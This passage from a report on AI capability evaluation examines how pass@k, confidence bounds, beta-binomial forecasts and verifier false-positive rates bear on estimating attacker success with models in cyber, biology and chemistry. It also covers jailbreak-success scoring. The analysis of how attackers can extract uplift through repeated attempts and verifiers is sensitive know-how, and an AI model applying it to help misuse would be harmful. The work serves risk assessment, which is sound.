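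Liu's paper goes further and argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k at larger k. The proof describes a model as a mixture of fixed methods, as in the example, and assumes that each method is the only one that works on some of the tasks. Any training that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on at least one task. For the curves to cross, this drop must also affect the hardest tasks. The conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because these assumptions may not hold. If one method is at least as good as the others on every task, a model can switch to it without lowering its success rate on any task. The proof also excludes the possibility that training teaches the model a new method, since it treats the methods as fixed.

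### The effect of reinforcement learning

Developers now commonly improve models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. This should raise pass@1. Its effect on pass@k at large k matters for dangerous capabilities, because an earlier version of a model that looks safer could be more useful to an attacker willing to make many attempts.

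In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training on maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models (the versions before training) overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The distribution of p had moved towards both ends, with more problems that the trained models solved almost every time and more that they never solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ones.

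A smaller experiment supports the first half of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) selected 29 school maths problems that a model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. The untrained model then made 64 random attempts at each problem. Its pass@k was 23.5% at k = 1, 91% at k = 16 and 100% at k = 64, so it could already solve all of them.

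Some of the published crossings may be due to chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that estimates for neighboring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt, only one met this requirement, and it no longer did once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

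The token limit mattered a great deal, because base models tend to write longer answers and a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts. On one set of 1,000 problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of a base model's attempts and 12.2% of the trained model's, and the curves didn't cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the base model moved significantly ahead at larger k. An evaluator who allows too few tokens per attempt can therefore get the comparison at large k wrong, even with many attempts.

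Yang then ran a cleaner test with the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems that had not been in the training data of one of the models. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss up to 128 attempts. The losses were small. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models led its base model by 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.1 at k = 128. In a separate experiment, four versions of a model trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Another version, trained on example solutions instead, stayed ahead throughout.

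The losses came from a small number of problems. Yang found that training also improved results on hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model never succeeded and kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Such a drop barely affects pass@1 but can greatly reduce pass@k when k is large. If p on a task drops from 1% to 0.01%, pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%.

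*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in a model's answers to training that goes on too long. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the model's pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. A problem it solved at least once in eight attempts probably has a pass@256 close to 100% already, so more training on it can barely raise that score but can still make the model's answers less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

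They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. This is weak evidence against the view that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

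The clearest exception to the crossing pattern is *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of models that write formal specifications of what a program should do. It compared a 27-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version was ahead at every k up to 256, where it reached 96.3% against 85.7%, and it needed eight attempts to beat the earlier version's score at 256. Within 256 attempts, the later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one didn't, while the earlier one solved one problem that the later one didn't. However, the earlier version had already been trained on examples, so this is not a comparison with a base model.

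Most of these experiments test a model that writes a single answer, whereas a cyber evaluation tests an agent that acts over many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent that had to search for information, with up to five rounds per attempt. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the base and trained agents performed almost equally at small k, and the trained agent pulled ahead as k grew. After 64 attempts, the trained agent had solved 81 of 100 questions and the base agent had solved 77. On maths problems without the search tool, both solved 84.

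Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can give agents new capabilities on tasks that require several dependent steps. This is plausible and, if true, would make the single-answer results a poor guide to cyberattacks, which usually have many such steps. But the trained agent's lead of four questions comes from five that only it solved and one that only the base agent solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

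## What a few attempts can and cannot show

The growth curves in the previous section use up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often run ten or fewer, because one attempt at a long cyberattack can use as many as 100 million tokens. With so few attempts, chance strongly affects every measure.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's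 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The obvious estimate of p from three successes in ten is 30%, but quite different values could have produced the same result. If p were 6.7%, ten attempts would yield three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. If p were 65.2%, they would yield three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The values in between form the 95% confidence interval, so p could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. (This is the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time.)

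For an attacker with three attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@3 is 70.8%. Putting both ends of the interval for p into 1 − (1 − p)^3 gives a range of 19% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the attacker would probably fail or almost certainly succeed. The uncertainty matters less for a more patient attacker, because even if p is only 6.7%, thirty attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

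The results don't establish any difference between the two checkpoints, even though one succeeded in six of ten attempts and the other in only three. If both had the same p, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

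Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is better. It completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did. Assuming the earlier version also had ten attempts, a gap this large across the two networks combined would occur by chance about 7% of the time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also distinguishes an early version of the model, close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, from a much stronger one released in April. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably more capable, but the scores of 3 and 6 on "The Last Ones" add little evidence for this.

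The interval from 7% to 65% also applies only to this network and setup. AISI gave the model access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model was still making progress at the token limit, so a larger budget would probably raise p, while defenders would probably lower it. More attempts would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model would do against a different network.

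*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* uses a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks to show how adding attempts differs from adding tasks. The average success rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as if each came from a separate task gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. AISI had only two networks for testing whole attacks.

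### No successes

Before Mythos Preview, the best model on "The Last Ones" was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Its estimated success rate is 0%, but ten failures don't show that it can't complete the attack.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, ten attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p is 25.9%, and a larger p would make ten failures even less likely. So after ten failures in ten attempts, p is probably no higher than about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound.

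The next table shows what these results imply for attackers with different numbers of attempts. The first row gives two-sided intervals, and the other rows give one-sided upper bounds.

| Evaluator's result | p | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 19% to 96% | 50% to almost 100% | 99.9% to almost 100% |
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% | up to 59% | up to 95% | up to almost 100% |
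| 0 of 100 | up to 3% | up to 9% | up to 26% | up to 95% |

Ten failures are almost no evidence about whether an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed. If p is 25.9%, ten attempts in a row will all fail 5% of the time, but the chance that all 100 fail is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. A hundred failures are not much more reassuring, since the same attacker could still have a 95% chance of success. In general, n failures in a row only show that pass@n is probably below 95%.

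An evaluator who wants to rule out more needs many more attempts than the attacker has. To show with 95% confidence that pass@k is below some level q, all of the evaluator's attempts must fail, and their number must be at least

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

An evaluator would need to see about 430 failures in a row to show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 2,840 to show that the chance is below 10%. Few evaluators could make that many attempts at a 20-hour attack.

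These bounds are worst cases, and Opus 4.6 may well have a p close to zero. The number of completed steps helps in judging the risk, because an agent that always gets stuck halfway is less worrying than one that often fails at the last step. But a report that gives only a success rate and its standard error can hide the uncertainty about p entirely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that the usual estimate of the standard error uses c/n in place of p, so it is zero when no attempt succeeds.

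A few attempts also leave the success rate uncertain when every attempt succeeds. AISI made five attempts per capture-the-flag task with recent models. Five successes out of five are compatible with a per-attempt success rate p as low as 55%, and at that rate five more attempts would all succeed only 5% of the time.

### Why extending a straight line fails

The bounds above assume nothing about how hard a task is likely to be. With results for many tasks, an evaluator can try to predict pass@k for a k much larger than the number of attempts at each task. The unbiased estimator can't do this, since it needs at least k attempts per task.

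The simplest method is to calculate pass@k for every k up to n, plot it against k with both axes logarithmic, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that this works badly. The most visible fault is that the line often rises above 100%. For example, in the task set from the previous section where p follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 45.3%. A straight line through these two points predicts a pass@100 of 205%, but the correct figure is 79.8%. The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted avoids this fault because it can't exceed 100%.

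Other problems affect both versions. Fitting a line by least squares assumes that the points are separate measurements with equal noise. But if an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task, all ten points are calculated from a single count of successes, so they look like much more evidence than they are. The noise also varies from point to point. If p is 10%, the standard deviation of the estimate from ten attempts is 9.5 percentage points for pass@1 and 47.7 for pass@10.

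The power law may not hold for the tasks in question, or it may hold only at large k. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger up to about k = 13, so an evaluator with ten attempts per task mostly sees a failure rate that falls quickly. On a log-log plot, extending the line through k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.4% at k = 1,000. The actual rate is 2.6%, because by then the second term accounts for almost all of it.

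### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across the tasks, with unknown shape parameters α and β. A Beta distribution can describe tasks of similar difficulty, tasks spread evenly from easy to hard, or a mixture of very easy and very hard ones.

For any choice of α and β, the evaluator can calculate how likely each result is. If p were known, the number of successes in n attempts would follow the binomial distribution. Averaging over all possible values of p gives the beta-binomial distribution:

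probability of c successes = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, a standard function that computers can evaluate directly. The evaluator calculates this probability for the result on every task, multiplies the probabilities together, and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which works out as

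pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The fit works because the spread of results contains information that the average doesn't. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts overall, with ten attempts at each of many tasks. If every task had a p of 10%, the model would fail all ten attempts on 35% of the tasks. If p followed the Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, that share would be 55%. An evaluator who sees about 55% has good reason to prefer the second distribution, which predicts a pass@100 of 79.8% instead of 99.997%.

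A task with no successes counts as evidence that p is small, but not that it is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also used a Beta distribution in an earlier method, but they sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted the distribution to the binned rates. Kazdan and colleagues found that this puts too many tasks close to p = 0 and consistently underestimates pass@k when k is large.

### Spending attempts on the hardest tasks

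The method also allows a different number of attempts at each task. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so the evaluator mainly needs to know whether a task the model has never solved has a p of 1%, 0.01% or zero. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. A task the model solves on the first attempt gets no more attempts until every other task has a success, so most of the budget can go to tasks the model keeps failing.

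They support the rule with a calculation for the shortcut estimator, with c/n in place of p. If the evaluator somehow knew each p, the most precise forecast would come from making the number of attempts at each task proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1))

For k = 100, a task with a p of 0.5% should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with a p of 5%. The ideal number of attempts is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5% here, and falls for harder tasks. A task with a p of 0.05% should get only half as many attempts as one with a p of 0.5%.

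In simulations, the rule helped most when a few tasks were very hard and the rest were easy. It also helped when half of the tasks had a p of 30% and the other half were impossible. When every task got the same number of attempts, the fit didn't separate impossible tasks from hard ones and predicted too high a pass@k. The rule made little difference when most tasks were hard, because there were few easy tasks on which to save attempts. Sets of hazardous tasks at the edge of a model's ability may often be like this. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the benefit of the rule from that of the beta-binomial fit.

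### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem, drawn from maths problems, programming contests and harmful requests that models should refuse. They hid most of the attempts, forecast pass@k from the rest, and compared the result with pass@k from the full data for k up to 1,000. Their main comparison used 10,000 attempts across all problems, or about 78 per problem for a set of 128. Their forecasts were the closest to the full data across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

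*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* provides an outside check on some of the same data. It applies the beta-binomial fit to the expected results of 64 attempts per problem, without the rule for choosing harder problems. The table below shows the resulting forecasts of pass@1,000 for versions of Llama 3. The last column gives the figures from all 10,000 attempts, with their 95% ranges.

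| Problems and model | Forecast | From 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 91.3% | 93.4% (92.9% to 94.0%) |
| MATH, 70 billion parameters | 95.7% | 97.0% (96.6% to 97.3%) |
| CodeContests, 70 billion parameters | 27.7% | 31.9% (30.9% to 33.0%) |
| GSM8K, 70 billion parameters | 99.999% | 99.79% (99.62% to 99.91%) |

The first three forecasts are too low by between one and four percentage points. This is quite accurate for a prediction so far beyond the data, although an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would rather overestimate. The GSM8K forecast is even closer in percentage points, but the failure rate it implies is about 200 times too low. The model solved each of 126 of the 127 problems in more than a fifth of its attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. Any Beta distribution that fits the 126 easier problems gives almost no probability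 to a problem this hard. An attacker with 1,000 attempts at that problem would succeed about 73% of the time, while the forecast implies near-certain success.

Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about the true pass@1,000. On CodeContests, the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Some of these may be solvable but very hard, so the table's estimates are calculated by adding half a success and half a failure to every problem's results. This gives a pass@1,000 of 31.9%, but if p is exactly zero for all 87 problems, the figure is 28.7%.

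The same paper also calculates, without assuming a Beta distribution, how much a test can show. With 16 attempts per problem, the results for the smaller model on MATH are compatible with a pass@1,000 anywhere from 83% to 99.9%. Adding more problems of the same kind would not narrow this range, because it already assumes an unlimited number of them. Increasing the attempts per problem to 64 would narrow it to between 93.2% and 93.4%. A real test also has sampling noise. For 128 problems with 16 attempts each, a cautious 95% interval that uses only the share of unsolved problems typically runs from 58% to almost 100%. A single-number forecast therefore depends partly on the assumed distribution, and the paper recommends reporting it separately from direct estimates.

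Kazdan and colleagues state several limits of their work. They predicted success over at most thousands of attempts, but developers may need forecasts for numbers several orders of magnitude higher. Their data can't measure a p below about 1 in 10,000. They also assume that each attempt starts afresh with the same p, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures. If the true distribution of difficulty isn't a Beta distribution, the forecast can remain wrong however many attempts the evaluator makes.

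None of this would help much with "The Last Ones", because the fit needs many tasks to estimate how difficulty varies, and two simulated networks aren't enough.

### Many different queries instead of repeated attempts

Pass@k assumes that the attacker repeats the same attempt. In practice, people can also reword a request, and a model in public use receives a vast number of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, presents a method for using a test with far fewer queries to predict what will happen across many.

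They start from the elicitation probability of a query, meaning the chance that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behavior. This is p again, with a query in place of a task. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance that the behavior appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When every query has the same p, this is the formula for pass@k. The probability that the behavior appears at least once can be large even if it is very unlikely on any single query. For example, if each of 90,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the probability of seeing it at least once is 59%.

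Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues found that −log(p), where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, roughly follows a power law in the number of queries. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

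Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a p of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably show no unwanted behavior, but evaluators could still forecast it by extrapolating from the values of p.

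For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 hazardous substances. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. They calculated this probability from the model's predictions for each token, without generating thousands of answers. Other harmful answers didn't count, so these figures understate the total risk from each query.

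Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The typical error in the worst-query forecasts was still a factor of about 50, so some of them must have been very far off. In a safety test, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the test queries.

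A tenfold error in a forecast can be the difference between a reassuring result and an alarming one. If the true p of the worst query is 0.1%, a forecast within a factor of ten could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. An attacker who repeats that query 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, but the forecast could put that chance anywhere from about 10% to almost 100%.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they generated 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were right about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. This test is closer to real use, although an answer that contains the right term isn't necessarily usable.

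The forecasts depend on ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort them, and a small test set may not reach the range where the power law holds. Jones and colleagues tested predictions over at most three orders of magnitude, while public models receive billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but an attacker who changes the wording after each failure may find queries unlike any in the test.

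Applying the method to cyber agents would be expensive. An evaluator can't calculate the probability of a successful 32-step attack from the model's predictions for a few tokens, so they would have to make many full attempts with each of hundreds of different prompts. A test with only ten attempts, like AISI's, can't show how much a better prompt would raise p.

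## Whether the attacker can recognise a success

Pass@k counts an attempt as a success when the evaluator's scorer accepts it, and the scorer has the flag or the answer key, which an attacker usually lacks. To use a success, the attacker needs a verifier, meaning any way to tell a successful attempt from a failed one. Pass@k equals the attacker's chance of a usable success only if the verifier identifies a successful attempt whenever the k attempts include one.

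### Choosing one answer from 10,000

Brown and colleagues, who measured the growth of pass@k up to 10,000 attempts, also measured how much of that growth someone without the answer key could use. They tried three ways of choosing one of the 10,000 answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to each of 128 MATH problems. They took a majority vote, picked the answer rated highest by a reward model (a separate model trained to rate answers), or took a vote weighted by those ratings.

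As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. After 10,000 attempts, the model had found a correct answer to nearly every problem, but all three selection methods still chose a wrong answer more than half the time.

Voting can't select a rare correct answer. A reward model could in principle select it, but this one didn't. Newer evidence suggests that selection stops improving early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and calculated how often the highest-scoring of k answers was correct. The median curve of accuracy against k came within about three percentage points of its best value by k = 10.

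A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so anyone with the checker can use every gain in pass@k on formal proofs.

### The share of accepted attempts that are correct

Suppose the attacker's verifier always accepts a correct attempt, and accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false positive rate. An attempt is correct with probability p. It is wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p) × f. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is therefore

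p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If the chance p that an attempt is correct is 1% and the verifier's false positive rate f is 5%, 1,000 attempts contain about 10 correct ones and 990 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 10 correct attempts and about 50 of the wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted attempts are correct. If f is 0.1%, it accepts about one wrong attempt, and 91% of the accepted attempts are correct. For a task this hard, the false positive rate has to be well below 1% before the attacker can trust an accepted attempt.

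The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand attempts would give about 100 correct ones among 600 accepted, which is still 17%.

If the attacker acts on one accepted attempt chosen at random, their chance of success is this share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a study of how to divide a computing budget between generating answers and checking them, derives the result:

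chance of success = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here s = p + (1 − p) × f is the probability that the verifier accepts a given attempt. The table shows the result for a task where p = 1%.

| Attempts | pass@k | Acting on one accepted attempt, f = 0.1% | Acting on one accepted attempt, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91.0% | 16.8% |

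Iyengar also proves that if the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, pass@k exceeds the attacker's chance of success by at most k × f. With ten attempts and an f of 0.1%, pass@k is at most one percentage point too high. With an f of 5%, the attacker gains almost nothing after the hundredth attempt, but pass@k keeps rising to nearly 100%.

An attacker who can try out the accepted attempts one after another is in a better position. With an f of 5%, they need about six tries on average to reach one that works, compared with 100 without a verifier. Trying an attempt out is a second, more reliable check, so the verifier is more useful when each try is difficult or risky. Running a program on one's own computer takes almost no effort, while a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders.

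Verifiers also reject some correct attempts. An attacker can make up for this with more attempts if retrying is easy, but not if only one attempt is possible. In Iyengar's data on an agent that repairs software, a model that judged the agent's patches reduced the share of problems solved with one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct patches.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

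Programming tasks are convenient for studying false positives because researchers can pair a weak check with a thorough one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this with HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

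In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed anyway, because the original tests used only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues found, across several model families, that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. More attempts can't raise a model's success rate above the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt, so they couldn't have caught up even with unlimited attempts. The effect came largely from the tasks with the poorest tests, so better tests would shrink it.

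Part of the explanation is that if p falls in the formula and f stays the same, a larger share of the accepted attempts is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematical reasoning, derives the same relationship from Bayes' theorem. A weak model that needs a thousand attempts to match a strong model's pass@1 may therefore be much less useful to an attacker with a poor verifier.

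Stroebl and colleagues then penalised mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. The model stopped at its first passing program or when it reached a limit on attempts. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The best limit was often below ten in other settings too, and it was zero when the penalty for mistakes was high enough.

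This is consistent with the formula, in which the share of correct attempts is the same for any k, because the formula describes a single task. In a set of tasks, later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues observed that about 58% of the tasks were easy, with an average p of 87%, and the other 42% were hard, with an average p of 13%. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. Therefore, 96% of accepted programs are correct on an easy task, but only 37% on a hard one. The tests accept the first attempt on 90% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones.

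Suppose an accepted wrong program loses as many points as a correct program earns. Each attempt at a hard task then loses points on average, because it has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted. Across the whole set, a second attempt is still worthwhile because enough easy tasks remain, but a third is not, so the best limit is two attempts.

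Whether an attacker should also stop early depends on how much a mistake harms them. Stroebl and colleagues tried a range of penalties for mistakes but did not measure a real one. If a false positive only wastes a minute on the attacker's own computer, more attempts keep helping. The best limit on attempts also varied between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1 70B.

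### More judges and more tests

An attacker with a poor verifier could try to improve it by asking several models to judge each attempt. If three judges each accepted 5% of wrong attempts and their errors were independent, requiring all three to accept an attempt would reduce f, the share of wrong attempts accepted, to about 0.01%.

Real judges make many of the same mistakes as each other. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. But on GPQA, a set of science questions, the extra verdicts raised the success rate by 1.2 points when the judges chose from four answers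 and by 4.8 points when they chose from 64.

More tests may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies coding tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. A model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs, and the paper reports how often it chose a wrong program when it could have avoided the mistake. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made no difference on one benchmark and reduced these mistakes by only 2.59 points on the other, probably because a model that has accepted the false premise writes tests that depend on it.

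The false positive rate also depends on which model made the attempts. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar found that 17 models ranked in almost the same order by ability and by false positive rate, apparently because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch.

This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose Vicuna solves a task in 10% of attempts and GPT-4o in 90%. At these false positive rates, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's higher false positive rate has little effect here because it writes so few wrong programs. But dangerous capability tests often use tasks that even the strongest models rarely complete. If GPT-4o solved a task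 in only 1% of attempts and its false positive rate were still 31%, only 3% of its accepted programs would be correct.

### Cyber, biology and chemistry

Attackers probably have better verifiers in cybersecurity than in any other field. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most audits underrate attackers, whose strong verifiers and financial motive help them keep improving their agents. With only eight GPU-hours, the researchers improved an agent's results on InterCode's capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

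The argument is convincing for tasks where the attacker can easily see whether an attempt worked. For example, an attacker trying to take control of a machine can run commands on it only if the exploit works, and can often test the exploit first on their own copy of the software. In such cases f is close to zero and pass@k is a reasonable measure of how much repeated attempts help.

A capture-the-flag task may still give a clearer signal than a real target, because finding the flag proves success. Nobody has marked the valuable files on a company's network, so an agent may return with data that looks important but isn't. Some goals, such as staying unnoticed, are even harder to check, because the attacker can't see an alarm on the defender's screen. A pass@k measured with flags is therefore better evidence about breaking into a system than about what an attacker could achieve once inside.

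For some other harms, an attacker can recognise a success by reading the output. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a harassing message can do harm simply as text, whereas help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and practical. They also warn that an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong or infeasible.

That warning matters most in biology and chemistry, where the decisive check is often laboratory work that may take weeks and require equipment and skill. A failed experiment is also ambiguous, because the instructions may have been wrong or the person may have carried them out badly.

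Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a laboratory problem are correct and each check takes three weeks. Someone who tests the answers one at a time, in random order, will need almost six years on average to find a correct one. An expert who can reject 95% of the wrong answers by reading them will need about four months. But someone with that much expertise probably needs the model less. A novice would gain more from a correct answer but is less able to recognise it, so for a novice pass@1 is usually closer to the real risk than pass@100.

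A novice could ask another model to check the answers. Evidence on how well this works is limited and mostly comes from exam questions. On MATH-500, a scoring system that combines several judges and reward models picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the problems. On GPQA's science questions, it did so for only about 43%, which was worse than using a single judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, which is far behind current models. Better judges would make repeated attempts more useful to a novice, and a computer can already check answers to some scientific problems quickly. The difference between the domains therefore comes from how good the available verifiers are and how easy they are to run, and it could narrow.

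### Errors in the evaluator's own scorer

The evaluator's scorer can also accept wrong attempts, and in pass@k these errors accumulate. One false positive is enough to mark a task as solved. If the model never succeeds and the scorer independently accepts a share f of the failed attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of k is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a scorer that marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. With 50 attempts per task, it would count 39.5% of the tasks as solved even if the model had solved none.

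Their own experiment shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. It tested whether a model would answer harmful requests, not whether it had a dangerous skill, but the same arithmetic applies. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Llama 2-7B-Chat to each of 50 requests with fixed wording and counted the requests with at least one success.

| Scorer | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
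|---|---|
| Keywords: the answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model that grades refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 50% |
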